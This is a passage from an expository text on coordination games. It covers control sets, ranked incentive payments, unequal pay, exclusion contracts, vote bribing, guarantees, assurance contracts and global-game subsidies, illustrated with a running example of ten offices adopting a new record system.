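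Finding the smallest direct control set remains NP-complete in coordination games on networks, where players want to match their neighbours. With two actions, a planner can find an approximate answer by treating the problem as a version of the dominating set problem, which asks for a group that contains enough neighbours of everyone outside it. This method fails with three or more actions, because the number of neighbours a player needs then depends on which actions those neighbours have given up.

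The planner can also approximate the smallest control set in any game where controlling additional players never makes anyone less willing to switch. Suppose all players cost the same to control. The planner finds a player who is still unwilling and takes control of that player and everyone else whose choice affects that player's payoff. Any control set must contain at least one of these players. The planner then moves on to the next unwilling player. If no payoff depends on the choices of more than f players, the final group is at most f times as large as the smallest control set. On a square grid, where a payoff depends on a player's own choice and those of up to four neighbours, f is 5.

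Polevoy and Schweichhart suggest that the hardness results explain why planners are rarely seen calculating the best control set and pressuring its members. Hardness can't be the reason in a committee of twenty, where a computer can try every group. A more likely reason is that planners don't know people's thresholds, which all these methods take as given.

### Searching backwards from the new state

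For supermodular games in general, Como and colleagues propose a random search that starts with every player on the new action and tries to take players out. At each step, the computer does the following:

1. It picks one player at random.
2. It checks whether this player would be willing to choose the new action, given who is on it at the moment. If not, nothing changes.
3. If the player is willing and is on the new action, the computer moves them to the old one.
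4. If the player is willing but is on the old action, the computer moves them back to the new one with a small probability ε.

The players left on the new action always form a sufficient control set. Each player was willing to return at the time they were removed, so the removed players will rejoin in reverse order. The planner can stop the search at any time and use the smallest group found so far.

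The occasional return in step 4 is necessary because removal alone can get stuck. In a ring of four players who each switch if at least one of their two neighbours has, controlling any one player is enough to switch the others.

| Move | Why the player is willing | Left on the new action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Take out 2 | 1 and 3 are on it | 1, 3, 4 |
| Take out 4 | 1 and 3 are on it | 1, 3 |
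| Put back 2 | 1 and 3 are on it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Take out 3 | 2 is on it | 1, 2 |
| Take out 2 | 1 is on it | 1 |

After the second removal, players 1 and 3 have no neighbours on the new action, so neither would rejoin unless controlled. A search that only removed players would stop there, with a group twice as large as necessary. In this ring, that would happen one time in three. The same problem arises with the ten offices if the five most willing are removed first. The other five have four companions each but need at least six, so removal stops at five, although two are enough.

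In the long run, the share of time the search spends at a particular group of k players is proportional to ε^k, so a smaller group gets a larger share. For the ring, the search spends about 65 percent of its time at single players when ε is 0.3 and about 86 percent when ε is 0.1. As ε approaches zero, the share spent at the smallest groups approaches 100 percent, but the search also takes longer to escape from poor groups. Como and colleagues save time by skipping steps that would change nothing. Their theorem does not limit how long the search may take, and since the problem is NP-complete, a guarantee that the search is always fast would be very surprising.

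### Better than picking the best-connected players

Como and colleagues tested the search on majority games in random networks of up to 70 players. They set ε to 0.3 and ran 100n² steps for n players, or 490,000 steps for 70 players. In one set of networks, each pair of players had a 40 percent chance of being linked, and the other set was sparser. For small networks, they also tried every possible group and confirmed that the search had found the true minimum.

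Como and colleagues then chose the same number of players as in the group the search had found, but picked those with the most neighbours, a common rule of thumb. In the larger networks, only about 30 percent of players ended up on the new action. This does not mean that the rule needs three times as many people, because spread by thresholds can stall for lack of a few more adopters. When they instead kept adding well-connected players until everyone switched, the groups were about as small as those from a short run of the search. A longer run found smaller groups, while purely random selection needed larger groups than even a short run.

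One variant of the rule repeatedly picks the best-connected player who has not yet switched and lets the others respond before picking again. It needs only about n² calculations, so it is a reasonable choice when computing time is short. But these random networks lack the tightly knit clusters that Morris's cohesion measures. In a network with such clusters, the best-connected players may all belong to a few of them, and the rule could do considerably worse.

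### Opinions, broadcasts and lower thresholds

*Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) adapts the random search to a model in which people's actions and opinions affect each other. Checking a given group takes longer in this model because the computer must recalculate everyone's opinions after each round of switching. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* estimates that the check takes about n³ operations. *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (2026) covers a planner who can only broadcast information to selected people. It provides a check that finishes in at most n rounds and a heuristic for keeping the audience small.

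In another extension, *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2026) lets the planner lower players' thresholds instead of forcing a few players to switch, with the goal of minimizing the total reduction. The planner must find the best order for players to join, since each player needs help only with the part of their threshold that earlier adopters have not met. This problem is also NP-complete. When all thresholds are one half, the minimum total reduction depends on the smallest number of separate paths that can cover the network, provided that the paths can be given directions without creating a loop.

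Minimizing the total amount of help, rather than the number of offices helped, can reverse the choice of which offices to target. Forcing the offices with requirements 9 and 8 to go first involves only two offices, but their shortfalls are 9 and 7, or 16 in total. If the offices instead join from the lowest requirement to the highest, the first six have shortfalls of 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the last four need no help. The total is then 7, and all of it goes to the more willing offices.

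## Paying players in a ranked order so that all of them join

Paying an office 2 to adopt the new record system affects its decision in the same way as lowering its requirement by 2. A planner who can't give orders can therefore pay offices to join, but the payments have to make the new state the only equilibrium. In the ten offices, the new state is already an equilibrium, but nobody moves because the old state is one too. Economists call designing incentives to leave only the desired equilibrium unique implementation.

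*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) brings much of the research on this problem into one framework. It begins with two players, here called A and B. A player who does nothing gets 0. Acting costs a player 1 if the other also acts and 2 if the other does not. Suppose a planner offers each player 1 for acting. It is then an equilibrium for both to act, because each breaks even. But it is also an equilibrium for neither to act, because a player who acted alone would receive 1 and lose 2.

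Now suppose the planner offers 2 to A and 1 to B. A breaks even by acting alone, so any payment slightly above 2 makes A act whatever B does. B can count on A acting and therefore needs only 1. The planner spends 3 instead of 2, and the extra 1 removes the bad equilibrium. Offering 2 to both players would also remove it, but would cost 4.

### The ranking lemma

A ranking scheme extends this idea to any number of players. The planner puts the players in an order and pays each of them just enough to switch if everyone ranked earlier has switched and nobody ranked later has. In symbols, player i receives

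ωᵢ = uᵢ(0, Eᵢ) − uᵢ(1, Eᵢ),

where Eᵢ stands for the choices of the others when only those ranked before i have switched. The method is also known as divide and conquer. Much of the theory goes back to Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, who examined what changes when a planner can't simply steer players to the preferred equilibrium, or can't offer different contracts to different players. A planner can rank threats in the same way as payments, as a tax trial in Lima did.

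Halac's ranking lemma has two parts, and both require strategic complementarity:

1. Every ranking scheme leaves the new state as the only equilibrium, once the planner adds any amount, however small, to each payment.
2. Any other scheme that achieves this costs at least as much as some ranking scheme.

The first part holds because the player ranked first wants to switch whatever the others do. The next player knows this and also wants to switch, and so on down the order. If later players switch too, complementarity makes everyone more willing to do so, so nobody has a reason to go back.

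The second part applies to any set of payments that makes the new state the only equilibrium. At least one player must be willing to switch alone, or the old state would still be an equilibrium. That player ranks first. Another player must be willing to switch once the first has, or the group could settle with only one player switched. That player ranks second, and the same reasoning ranks everyone else. Each player must therefore be paid at least what the ranking scheme would pay them in this order.

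Without complementarity, the planner may not have to pay extra to rule out bad equilibria. If each player becomes *less* keen to switch as others switch, a payment that is enough when everyone else has switched is more than enough when they have not. Halac shows that the extra cost is then zero.

### Seven units or twenty-six

In the ten offices, the cost depends on the order. The planner can pay offices to adopt but can't charge them for adopting.

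| Requirement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment, lowest requirement first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **7** |
| Payment, highest requirement first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | **26** |

In ascending order of requirement, the payments cover the same shortfalls as when the planner lowers thresholds, and they again total 7. In descending order, the office with requirement 9 joins before anyone else has adopted, so it must be paid the full 9. The next office can count on one adopter and must be paid 7. The payments to all the offices in this order total 26.

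The orders differ in cost only because the planner cannot charge offices. In every pair of offices, the one that ranks later needs 1 less because the other has already joined. There are 45 pairs and the requirements add up to 52, so if the planner could charge offices, any order would cost 52 − 45 = 7. In descending order, the last four offices see more adopters than they need. Together they would pay 19 to join, but the planner cannot collect it.

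The smallest control sets had only two members. If both must adopt before anyone else does, the cheapest pair is an office with requirement 5 and one with requirement 6. The planner pays the first office 5. The second also needs only 5, because it can count on the first to adopt, so the total is 10. Paying the two most reluctant offices would cost 16.

However, the planner can let other offices join between these two. After the office with requirement 5 is paid 5, the offices with requirements 1, 2 and 3 join without payment. That makes four adopters, so the office with requirement 6 needs a payment of only 2. The total is again 7, but it goes to two offices instead of six.

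Paying the fewest players and paying the least money can still require paying different people. Suppose there are two willing offices with a requirement of 1 and two reluctant offices with a requirement of 3. Paying 3 to one reluctant office brings in all the others. It is cheaper to pay 1 to a willing office, which brings in the other willing one, and then 1 to a reluctant office, which brings in the last. This plan costs only 2 but requires paying two offices. It makes sense when money is scarce, while the single payment makes sense when each negotiation takes a lot of effort.

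Requiring equal payments makes the scheme much more expensive. The ten offices would need 2 each, or 20 in total, because at most three would adopt if the payment were any smaller.

The ascending scheme also has no margin for error. If the office with requirement 1 actually has a requirement of 2, a payment of 1 will not get it to adopt, and no office will start. The planner could protect against errors of this size by paying every office 1 more, which raises the total from 7 to 17. However, the payments can stop once every office has adopted. They can't stop in Halac's two-player case, because acting costs each player 1 even when both act.

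### Who should rank first

When players affect one another unequally, the order matters even if the planner can charge them. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, study a planner who wants a group to take part in something, such as opening shops in a mall. Each player could earn c elsewhere, and player i gains wᵢ(j) if player j takes part. For an order of players 1, 2, 3 and so on, the payments are

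c, c − w₂(1), c − w₃(1) − w₃(2), …

Suppose a department store and a small shop could each earn 10 elsewhere. The department store brings customers worth 6 to the shop, while the shop brings customers worth 1 to the department store. If the department store ranks first, the planner pays it 10 and the shop 4, for a total of 14. Ranking the shop first costs 10 + 9 = 19. In each pair, the planner saves what the later player gains from the earlier one, so the player who gains more from the other should go later.

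Bernstein and Winter describe this as a popularity tournament, in which player i beats player j if j gains more from i's presence than i gains from j's. If the results are consistent, the winners rank first and receive the most. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every order goes against at least one result, and the cheapest order is the one that goes against results with the smallest total difference in gains. They also show that, for a given total benefit, the planner pays less when players gain unequally from each other. If the store and the shop each gained 3.5 from the other, the total benefit would be the same, but either order would cost 16.5.

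Rents in real malls follow a similar pattern. Bernstein and Winter cite data from Gould and colleagues (2005) on more than 2,500 stores in 35 large American malls. Anchor stores, such as national brands, occupy over 58 percent of the space on average but pay only 10 percent of the rent. This fits the theory but is not strong evidence for it, because a mall owner would have reason to favour stores that attract customers even if no tenant worried about the others staying away.

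*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) gives a simple ranking rule for a large class of games called weighted potential games. In these games, the state of the whole group has a single score, called the potential. When one player changes action, their payoff changes by the change in the potential times that player's fixed weight. The rule is to rank the players with the lowest weights first.

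In a network, a player's weight is how much they value links with others divided by how much they matter to those others. The first payments therefore go to people who matter a lot to their contacts but care little about them. A person's position in the network affects how much they receive, but not their rank. This contradicts the common advice to give the best terms to the best-connected people. For a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute, a person's importance to others doesn't affect their rank either, so those who value the good least rank first.

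Chan's result also shows that the ranking scheme remains optimal under any assumption about the players' behaviour that is at least as pessimistic as expecting them to reach the state with the highest score. With two players and two actions, that state is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The result therefore addresses the worry that the scheme is too pessimistic because it protects against the worst equilibrium even if players would probably avoid it.

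In the ten offices every weight is 1, and the score is the number of pairs of adopters minus the adopters' total requirements. The score is 0 if no office adopts and 45 − 52 = −7 if all ten do. A planner who expects the offices to end up in the highest-scoring state therefore also has to spend 7. A planner could spend less only by being more optimistic about what the offices will do.

When players contribute different amounts, the largest contributor may have to come first. Halac describes such a model, which she published with Kremer and Winter in 2020. A firm raises capital from two investors who have 10 and 20 units. The project's chance of success is the total invested divided by 30, and the firm pays the investors only if the project succeeds. A safe investment would earn them 10 percent.

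| Ranked first | Return to the first investor | Return to the second investor | Cost to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investor with 20 | 15% on 20 = 3 | 10% on 10 = 1 | 4 |
| Investor with 10 | 30% on 10 = 3 | 10% on 20 = 2 | 5 |

An investor with 20 units who expects nobody else to invest faces a two-thirds chance of success, so he needs a return of 15 percent on success to match a safe 10 percent. An investor with 10 units who expects the same faces a one-third chance and needs 30 percent. The investor ranked second can count on all 30 units being invested, which makes success certain, so he needs only 10 percent. If the firm could rely on both to invest, it would pay 10 percent on all 30 units, or 3 units.

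The larger investor therefore gets the better return, and Halac shows that this holds more generally under a condition on how the chance of success rises with capital. The scheme widens any existing inequality. The firm also benefits from unequal wealth, since two investors with 15 units each would cost it more, at 4.5.

### Identical people, unequal pay

Ranking schemes treat identical people differently, which is an obvious objection to them. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) showed that this can be unavoidable in teams. If each worker's effort adds more to the chance of success when more colleagues work, the cheapest scheme gives every worker a different reward, even if they are equally able and do the same thing.

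The gap can be large, as in a project that succeeds only if both of its two workers complete their tasks. Working costs a worker 200 and guarantees that they complete their task, while a worker who shirks completes it one time in three. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays bonuses if it does. A worker with bonus b who expects the other to work gets b − 200 on average by working and b/3 by shirking, so a bonus of 300 is enough. A worker who expects the other to shirk gets b/3 − 200 by working and b/9 by shirking, so they need 900. The ranking scheme therefore pays 900 to one worker and 300 to the other.

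A tiny difference between workers can determine who gets the larger bonus. If working costs one of them 199 instead of 200, the cheapest scheme ranks that worker first, with a bonus of 895.50, while the other still gets 300.

The worker with the lower bonus might resent the difference and shirk. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested this in the laboratory with teams of three. Working cost a member 90 units of experimental money, and the team produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 goods depending on whether zero, one, two or three members worked. In some teams each member earned 4 units per good, while in others the members earned 3, 4 and 5, so the total paid per good was the same.

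The unequal rewards form a ranking scheme. The member with a reward of 5 gains 100 by working alone, the member with 4 gains 100 by joining one colleague, and the member with 3 gains 105 by joining two. With equal rewards, a member who works alone gains only 80, so there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works.

Goerg and colleagues found that teams with unequal rewards came close to maximum efficiency, and the lowest-paid members regularly worked. Teams with equal rewards did significantly worse. The same unequal rewards were significantly less effective when each additional worker added less to output than the one before, so inequality did not motivate people by itself. The study had only 11 or 12 teams in each condition, and six rounds of play can't show how resentment might build up in a workplace.

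*Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay* reports similar results from another experiment on Winter's game. Visible pay discrimination did not reduce effort, and it improved coordination as players gained experience. Players worked less when another person had chosen to pay them little, but they did so whether or not their colleagues got more. *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards* (Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye, 2022) finds that the best rewards are more unequal for players who dislike inequality and care about one another than for players who are purely selfish.

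### Hiding the ranks, or letting workers speak

Equal pay can also be cheaper than unequal pay if workers do not know their rank. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) propose a lottery that works roughly as follows for the two workers above. The firm draws a number from 1 to 100. It gives one randomly chosen worker a card with that number and the other a card with the next number. Each worker sees only their own card.

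A worker with card 1 gets a bonus of 900 and works whatever the other does. A worker with card 2 knows that the other has card 1 or card 3, with equal probability. Since a worker with card 1 always works, there is at least an even chance that the other works, and a bonus of 450 is enough. The same reasoning then applies to card 3 and each later card up to 100. A worker with card 101 knows that the other has card 100 and will work, so a bonus of 300 is enough. In almost every draw, both workers get 450, and the two bonuses total 903 on average, compared with 1,200 under the public ranking.

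The saving arises because reassurance reduces the necessary bonus most for the most pessimistic worker. A worker who is certain the other won't work needs a bonus of 900. Raising the probability he assigns to the other working from zero to one half cuts that bonus to 450, while raising it from one half to one saves only another 150. Giving both workers some confidence is therefore cheaper than giving all of it to one of them.

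The lottery works only if the cards stay secret. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to one another what the firm has offered them, in one equilibrium everyone does so and the firm's advantage disappears. They suggest this may help explain why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay.

A ranking scheme can also fail when offers are secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) find in *Private contracting with externalities* that divide-and-conquer offers can't occur in equilibrium when players see only their own offers and hold passive beliefs. A player with passive beliefs who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the other players' offers are still as expected.

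In Halac's two-player case, for example, B accepts 1 because A is supposed to get 2 and act whatever B does. But if B can't see A's offer, the planner can offer A only 1. A still assumes that B has the expected offer and will act, so A accepts. B can foresee this, and so no longer has a reason to trust that A will act whatever B does. The card lottery avoids the problem because the firm commits to the lottery in advance and the workers know its rules. A planner who can't make such a commitment should make the offers public.

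In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2026) proposes a way to keep pay public and equal. Before work begins, one of the two workers, the speaker, publicly chooses between "collaborate" and "monopolize". If the speaker chooses "collaborate", each worker gets a bonus of 303 if the project succeeds. If the speaker chooses "monopolize", the speaker's bonus is 906 and the other worker's is zero.

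- A speaker who monopolizes and works alone can expect 906/3 − 200 = 102.
- A speaker who collaborates and then shirks can expect at most 303/3 = 101.
- A speaker who collaborates and works gets 303 − 200 = 103 if the other worker works too.

It therefore never makes sense to choose "collaborate" and then shirk. The other worker can infer from "collaborate" that the speaker will work, and so works too, which makes "collaborate" the speaker's best choice. In larger teams, everyone except one member chooses in this way. If several choose "monopolize", the highest-ranked of them gets the large bonus. Rank affects only who may claim that bonus, so identical workers get identical pay when everybody collaborates.

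| Scheme for the two workers | Bonuses | Total | Does it rule out shirking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal and low | 300 and 300 | 600 | No |
| Public ranking | 900 and 300 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Equal and high | 900 and 900 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Hidden ranks | usually 450 and 450 | 903 | Yes, if the cards stay secret |
| Public messages | 303 and 303 | 606 | Yes, if workers draw the right inference |

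Yuan's scheme is the cheapest of those that rule out shirking, but it does so in a weaker sense, because a bad equilibrium remains in which the speaker monopolizes because both workers would shirk after "collaborate". Yuan eliminates this equilibrium by assuming that players never use a strategy when another strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better, and that they expect the same of each other. Real workers might not reason this finely when the payoffs are 101, 102 and 103. A firm could widen the gaps by offering 400 each for collaborating and 1,100 for monopolizing, which makes the three payoffs about 133, 167 and 200. The total would then be 800, still less than with hidden ranks.

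All these schemes assume that the planner can make offers to everyone who needs one. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, considers cases where the planner can't, as when a platform can sign contracts with major content creators but not with its many users. Guaranteeing the outcome then requires extra payments to the players who can be offered contracts, and the planner may do better to aim for a different outcome. This is less of a problem when the other players would join without being paid, as eight of the ten offices do when the planner pays only two.

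### Moving a group to a worse state

A planner can use ranked payments to harm the group, just as it can use control sets. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) studied how a monopolist might use contracts to keep out a competitor, and Segal and Whinston later developed the idea. Segal (1999) sets out the model in *Contracting with Externalities*. The monopolist offers compensation to buyers who promise never to buy from a rival. The more buyers sign, the less likely a rival is to enter the market, since it needs enough customers to cover its costs.

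Suppose there are ten buyers and a rival will enter only if at least six remain free to buy from it. Competition would be worth 10 to each free buyer, while the monopolist earns 6 from each buyer if it keeps the rival out. The first buyer knows the rival will enter if nobody signs, so the monopolist must pay that buyer 10. It must pay each of the next four 10 for the same reason. Once five have signed, the rival stays away, and the other five buyers get nothing whether they sign or not.

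The monopolist pays 50 to earn 60, a profit of 10. Five buyers break even and the other five lose 10 each, so the buyers together lose 50. The five who sign are a control set, and since the buyers are identical, any five will do. If the rival could survive with five customers instead of six, the monopolist would have to pay six buyers and gain nothing.

The monopolist could pay even less if the buyers were pessimistic, because a buyer who expects all the others to sign gains nothing by refusing and might as well sign for free. Ranked payments let the monopolist succeed even when the buyers are optimistic that others will refuse.

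Segal's general condition is that public offers lead too many players to join when joining harms those who stay out, because the planner can then pay people less to join. If joining benefits those who stay out, too few join. A corporate takeover can harm or benefit the shareholders who don't sell. When a raider would run the company badly or loot it, each shareholder who sells makes the remaining shares worth less, which gives the others more reason to sell.

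Bribes can have the same effect in a committee. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can buy a harmful decision at almost no cost by paying more for decisive votes. Suppose five members vote by majority on a proposal that would cost each of them 10. The outsider offers each member 11 for a yes vote if it is decisive and one cent if it is not. A member whose vote is decisive does better by voting yes, because 11 is more than the 10 they lose. A member whose vote is not decisive can't change the result, but gains a cent by voting yes. All five therefore vote yes, which means no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays only five cents in total.

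Unlike ranked payments, these bribes depend on how the others vote, which is why the outsider never has to pay the large sums. A secret ballot makes the offer much harder to carry out, because the outsider has to know how each member voted.

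## Guarantees, conditional pledges and partial subsidies

The outsider who wins a committee vote for five cents does so by promising large payments that never fall due. A planner can use the same kind of promise to help a group. The planner promises to cover the losses of offices that adopt the new record system if too few others adopt, rather than paying them to adopt. If the offices believe this, they all adopt, none of them makes a loss, and the planner pays nothing. The economists Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt proposed similar insurance for adopters in 1983.

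### Insuring the ten offices

An office with requirement k and n fellow adopters loses k − n if n is smaller than k. Suppose the planner promises to pay every adopter this shortfall. Adopting then never leaves an office worse off than keeping the old system, and it leaves the office better off if more than k others adopt. Since an indifferent office adopts, all ten adopt, regardless of what they expect the others to do. Each then has nine fellow adopters and no shortfall, so the planner owes nothing, whereas the ranked payments would have cost 7.

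The guarantee costs money if some offices stay out anyway. The table also shows the cost of a simpler promise to pay every adopter 1 for each office that stays out.

| Number of adopters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfalls, if the most willing adopt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfalls, if the most reluctant adopt | 9 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
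| 1 per office that stays out | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The planner owes the most for shortfalls, 18, when only the three or four most reluctant offices adopt. That bill wouldn't last if the offices can respond to one another. The offices with requirements 7, 8 and 9 are a sufficient control set, so the others would soon join them even if they had never believed the promise. The cheaper failures last longer. If only the offices with requirements 1, 2 and 3 adopt, nobody follows them, and the planner owes 1 for as long as the guarantee runs.

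The planner can reduce the risk by insuring only a sufficient control set, provided the other offices understand that the insured ones will adopt. The cheapest pair to insure is an office with requirement 5 and one with requirement 6. If no other office joined them, the planner would owe 4 + 5 = 9.

The simpler promise is useful when the planner doesn't know each office's requirement. An adopter with requirement k gets 9 − k however many others adopt, which is what it would get if all the others adopted. The planner only has to know that no requirement exceeds 9. But mistakes are more expensive, since the planner pays 9 if a single office stays out, instead of at most 1.

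*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) proposes payments of this type, called network subsidies, for renewable energy. Each user of renewables receives an amount that depends on how many others use them and is zero once everybody does. Heijmans also designs a version that combines subsidies with taxes and always balances its budget. In the example of the ten offices, the planner could charge each non-adopting office 1 per adopter. With four adopters, the other six offices would pay 24 in total, exactly what the adopters are owed.

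### The price of making an outcome safe

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, work out what such promises cost in general. Their planner can't change the rules, forbid anything or charge anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what everybody does. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions, those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A set of promises is a k-implementation of an outcome if the actions that produce the outcome are the only undominated ones, and the planner pays at most k when players take them.

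In their example, two users choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The planner wants user 1 on the fast provider and user 2 on the slow one, so it promises a payment of 10 to user 1 if both choose fast, and to user 2 if both choose slow.

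| | User 2 chooses fast | User 2 chooses slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 chooses fast | 13 and 3 | 6 and 4 |
| User 1 chooses slow | 4 and 6 | 2 and 12 |

User 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever user 2 does, and user 2 does better on the slow one whatever user 1 does. So they choose different providers, and neither promise has to be honored.

For a single outcome z in a finite game where everyone has at least two actions, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible price is

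k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where x runs over all the actions open to player i. This is the total that players could gain by leaving z one at a time while everyone else stays. Promises for all other situations are free, because those situations don't arise. The price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. So a planner can make any such equilibrium safe to play at no cost, with or without strategic complementarity. This includes bad equilibria, and somebody who preferred the old record system could use the same method to bring it back.

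The formula also shows that a guarantee becomes a permanent expense in the prisoner's dilemma version of the ten offices, because each office saves its cost k by going back. The planner must then pay the sum of the ten costs, 52, for as long as the offices are to stay. A planner who mistook this game for a stag hunt would wrongly expect to pay nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz show that finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard when the planner would accept any of several outcomes. *Game Implementation* (2022) considers sets of outcomes in which each player has a list of permitted actions and any combination of them is acceptable, and identifies which of these sets cost nothing to implement. Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that free implementation is not possible in general when the planner doesn't know the players' payoffs.

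Even a correctly calculated guarantee can fail if the planner can't see who did what, or if the players don't believe the planner will pay. For example, if the planner promises to cover all shortfalls in the ten offices but visibly has only 5 to spend, the reluctant offices have little reason to move. A reserve of 18 would make the promise credible, and the planner would get it back.

Players can also collude to collect the promised payments. The two users in the example earn 10 between them if they separate as planned. If both choose the fast provider, they earn 16, because the planner has to pay 10. User 2 loses 1 by doing so, but user 1 gains more than enough to compensate user 2. The ten offices cannot profit this way, because the guarantee only brings an adopter's payoff back up to 0. Covering losses is therefore safer than offering large rewards for being let down, even when the planner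 expects to pay nothing under either promise.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

Under a guarantee, the planner repays offices for the losses they suffer by adopting too early. An assurance contract prevents these losses by delaying the change until enough players have committed. Each player signs a promise to switch that binds only if the number of signatures reaches a stated threshold.

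If the threshold is ten signatures, no office can lose by signing, because either all ten adopt, which leaves nobody worse off, or nothing happens. But every office has a veto, including the office with requirement 9, which gains nothing from the change. A lower threshold removes the vetoes but exposes signers to more risk. With a threshold of seven, a signer can count on six others adopting, so the seven offices with requirements up to 6 can sign safely. Once they adopt, the offices with requirements 7, 8 and 9 follow without having signed. With a threshold of six, a signer can count on only five others, and just five offices have requirements that low. Seven is therefore the lowest threshold that enough offices can accept without risking even a temporary loss.

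The contract can still fail, because nobody signing is also an equilibrium. An office that expects few others to sign has no reason to sign either, since its signature would make no difference. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant* assurance contract, which pays the people who signed if the contract fails to reach its threshold.

Suppose the threshold is seven and each signer gets 1 if it isn't reached. For any of the seven most willing offices, there are three possibilities:

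- If fewer than six others sign, the contract fails, and signing earns 1 instead of 0.
- If exactly six others sign, one more signature brings the contract into force, and a signer does at least as well as under the old system.
- If seven or more others sign, the change happens anyway, and the office wants to be part of it.

Signing is never worse than not signing and sometimes better, so all seven sign and the planner pays nothing. If the contract fails, the planner owes at most 6, or 1 for each of six signers. The failure payment should be small compared with the gain from success. At 7 per signer, six offices could collect 42 from a failed contract. That is more than the 38 all ten would gain together from the new system, so the six could afford to pay the others not to sign.

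Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested the same idea in laboratory fundraising, where contributors to a project that misses its target get their money back plus a bonus. They found that these refund bonuses help projects reach their targets. Fundraising is a harder test than the ten offices, because people can enjoy a finished project without contributing to it.

Some real pledges have thresholds but no way to enforce them. The Free State Project asked American libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but most of the signers did not move in time. In a pure stag hunt, lack of enforcement does little harm, because each signer wants to switch once the others do. But moving is expensive, and the signers could not be sure that the others would move.

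### Subsidies that would persuade nobody alone

Guarantees and ranked payments both make at least one player willing to switch regardless of what the others do. Some economists argue that much weaker incentives can be enough. Suppose the planner pays each of the ten offices its requirement minus 4.5. The office with requirement 9 receives 4.5, the office with requirement 5 receives 0.5, and the office with requirement 1 pays 3.5. The payments total 7, the same as under the cheapest ranking scheme.

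Every office now needs 4.5 fellow adopters to break even. An office loses 4.5 if it adopts alone and gains 4.5 if all ten adopt. All-old and all-new are both still equilibria, so by the reasoning behind ranking schemes, the planner has achieved nothing.

The result changes if the offices are slightly unsure how good the new system is. Let x be an extra benefit from adopting, which may be negative, and let each office have its own private estimate of x with a small error. Game theorists call this a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993. Ignoring the small errors, the reasoning runs as follows:

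1. An office whose estimate is above 4.5 adopts even if it expects to be alone.
2. An office whose estimate is just below 4.5 knows that the others' estimates are about as likely to be above its own as below it. It therefore expects about 4.5 others to have higher estimates and to adopt, so it adopts too.
3. The others can work this out, so the estimate above which everyone adopts is lower than 4.5. An office just below the new cut-off can reason in the same way, and the cut-off keeps falling.
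4. An office at the cut-off always expects 4.5 fellow adopters on average, which is just enough to break even when x is 0. The cut-off therefore stops falling at 0.

The same argument applies to low estimates. An office with an estimate below −4.5 stays out even if everyone else adopts, and repeating the reasoning raises the cut-off for staying out to 0. Only one equilibrium remains, in which offices adopt if their estimate is above 0 and stay out if it is below. When the errors in the estimates are tiny, the offices almost always all make the same choice.

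Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, turns this into a formula for subsidies. If the planner wants all N players to switch whenever x is above a chosen level x̃, player i should receive

sᵢ = cᵢ − x̃ − [wᵢ(0) + wᵢ(1) + … + wᵢ(N − 1)] / N,

where cᵢ is what the player gets from the old action and wᵢ(n) is what the player gets from the new one, apart from x, when n others choose it. The average appears because a player at the cut-off considers every number of fellow adopters equally likely. In the ten offices, c is the requirement, the average is 4.5 and x̃ is 0.

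Heijmans calls the mechanism an unravelling effect. A subsidy makes one player more willing to switch. This makes a second player more willing, which in turn gives the first player more reason to switch. Each player must know about the others' subsidies and know that the others know, so the planner has to announce the subsidies publicly.

This formula gives identical players identical subsidies. For the two workers whose public ranking required bonuses of 900 and 300, a related formula gives each a bonus of 450, or 900 in total. This total is almost the same as under the secret card lottery, but the bonuses don't need to be secret. For payments tied to an action the planner can observe, *Equity and Efficiency* (Heijmans, 2024) finds that equal treatment costs no more than the best discriminatory scheme as uncertainty about payoffs vanishes.

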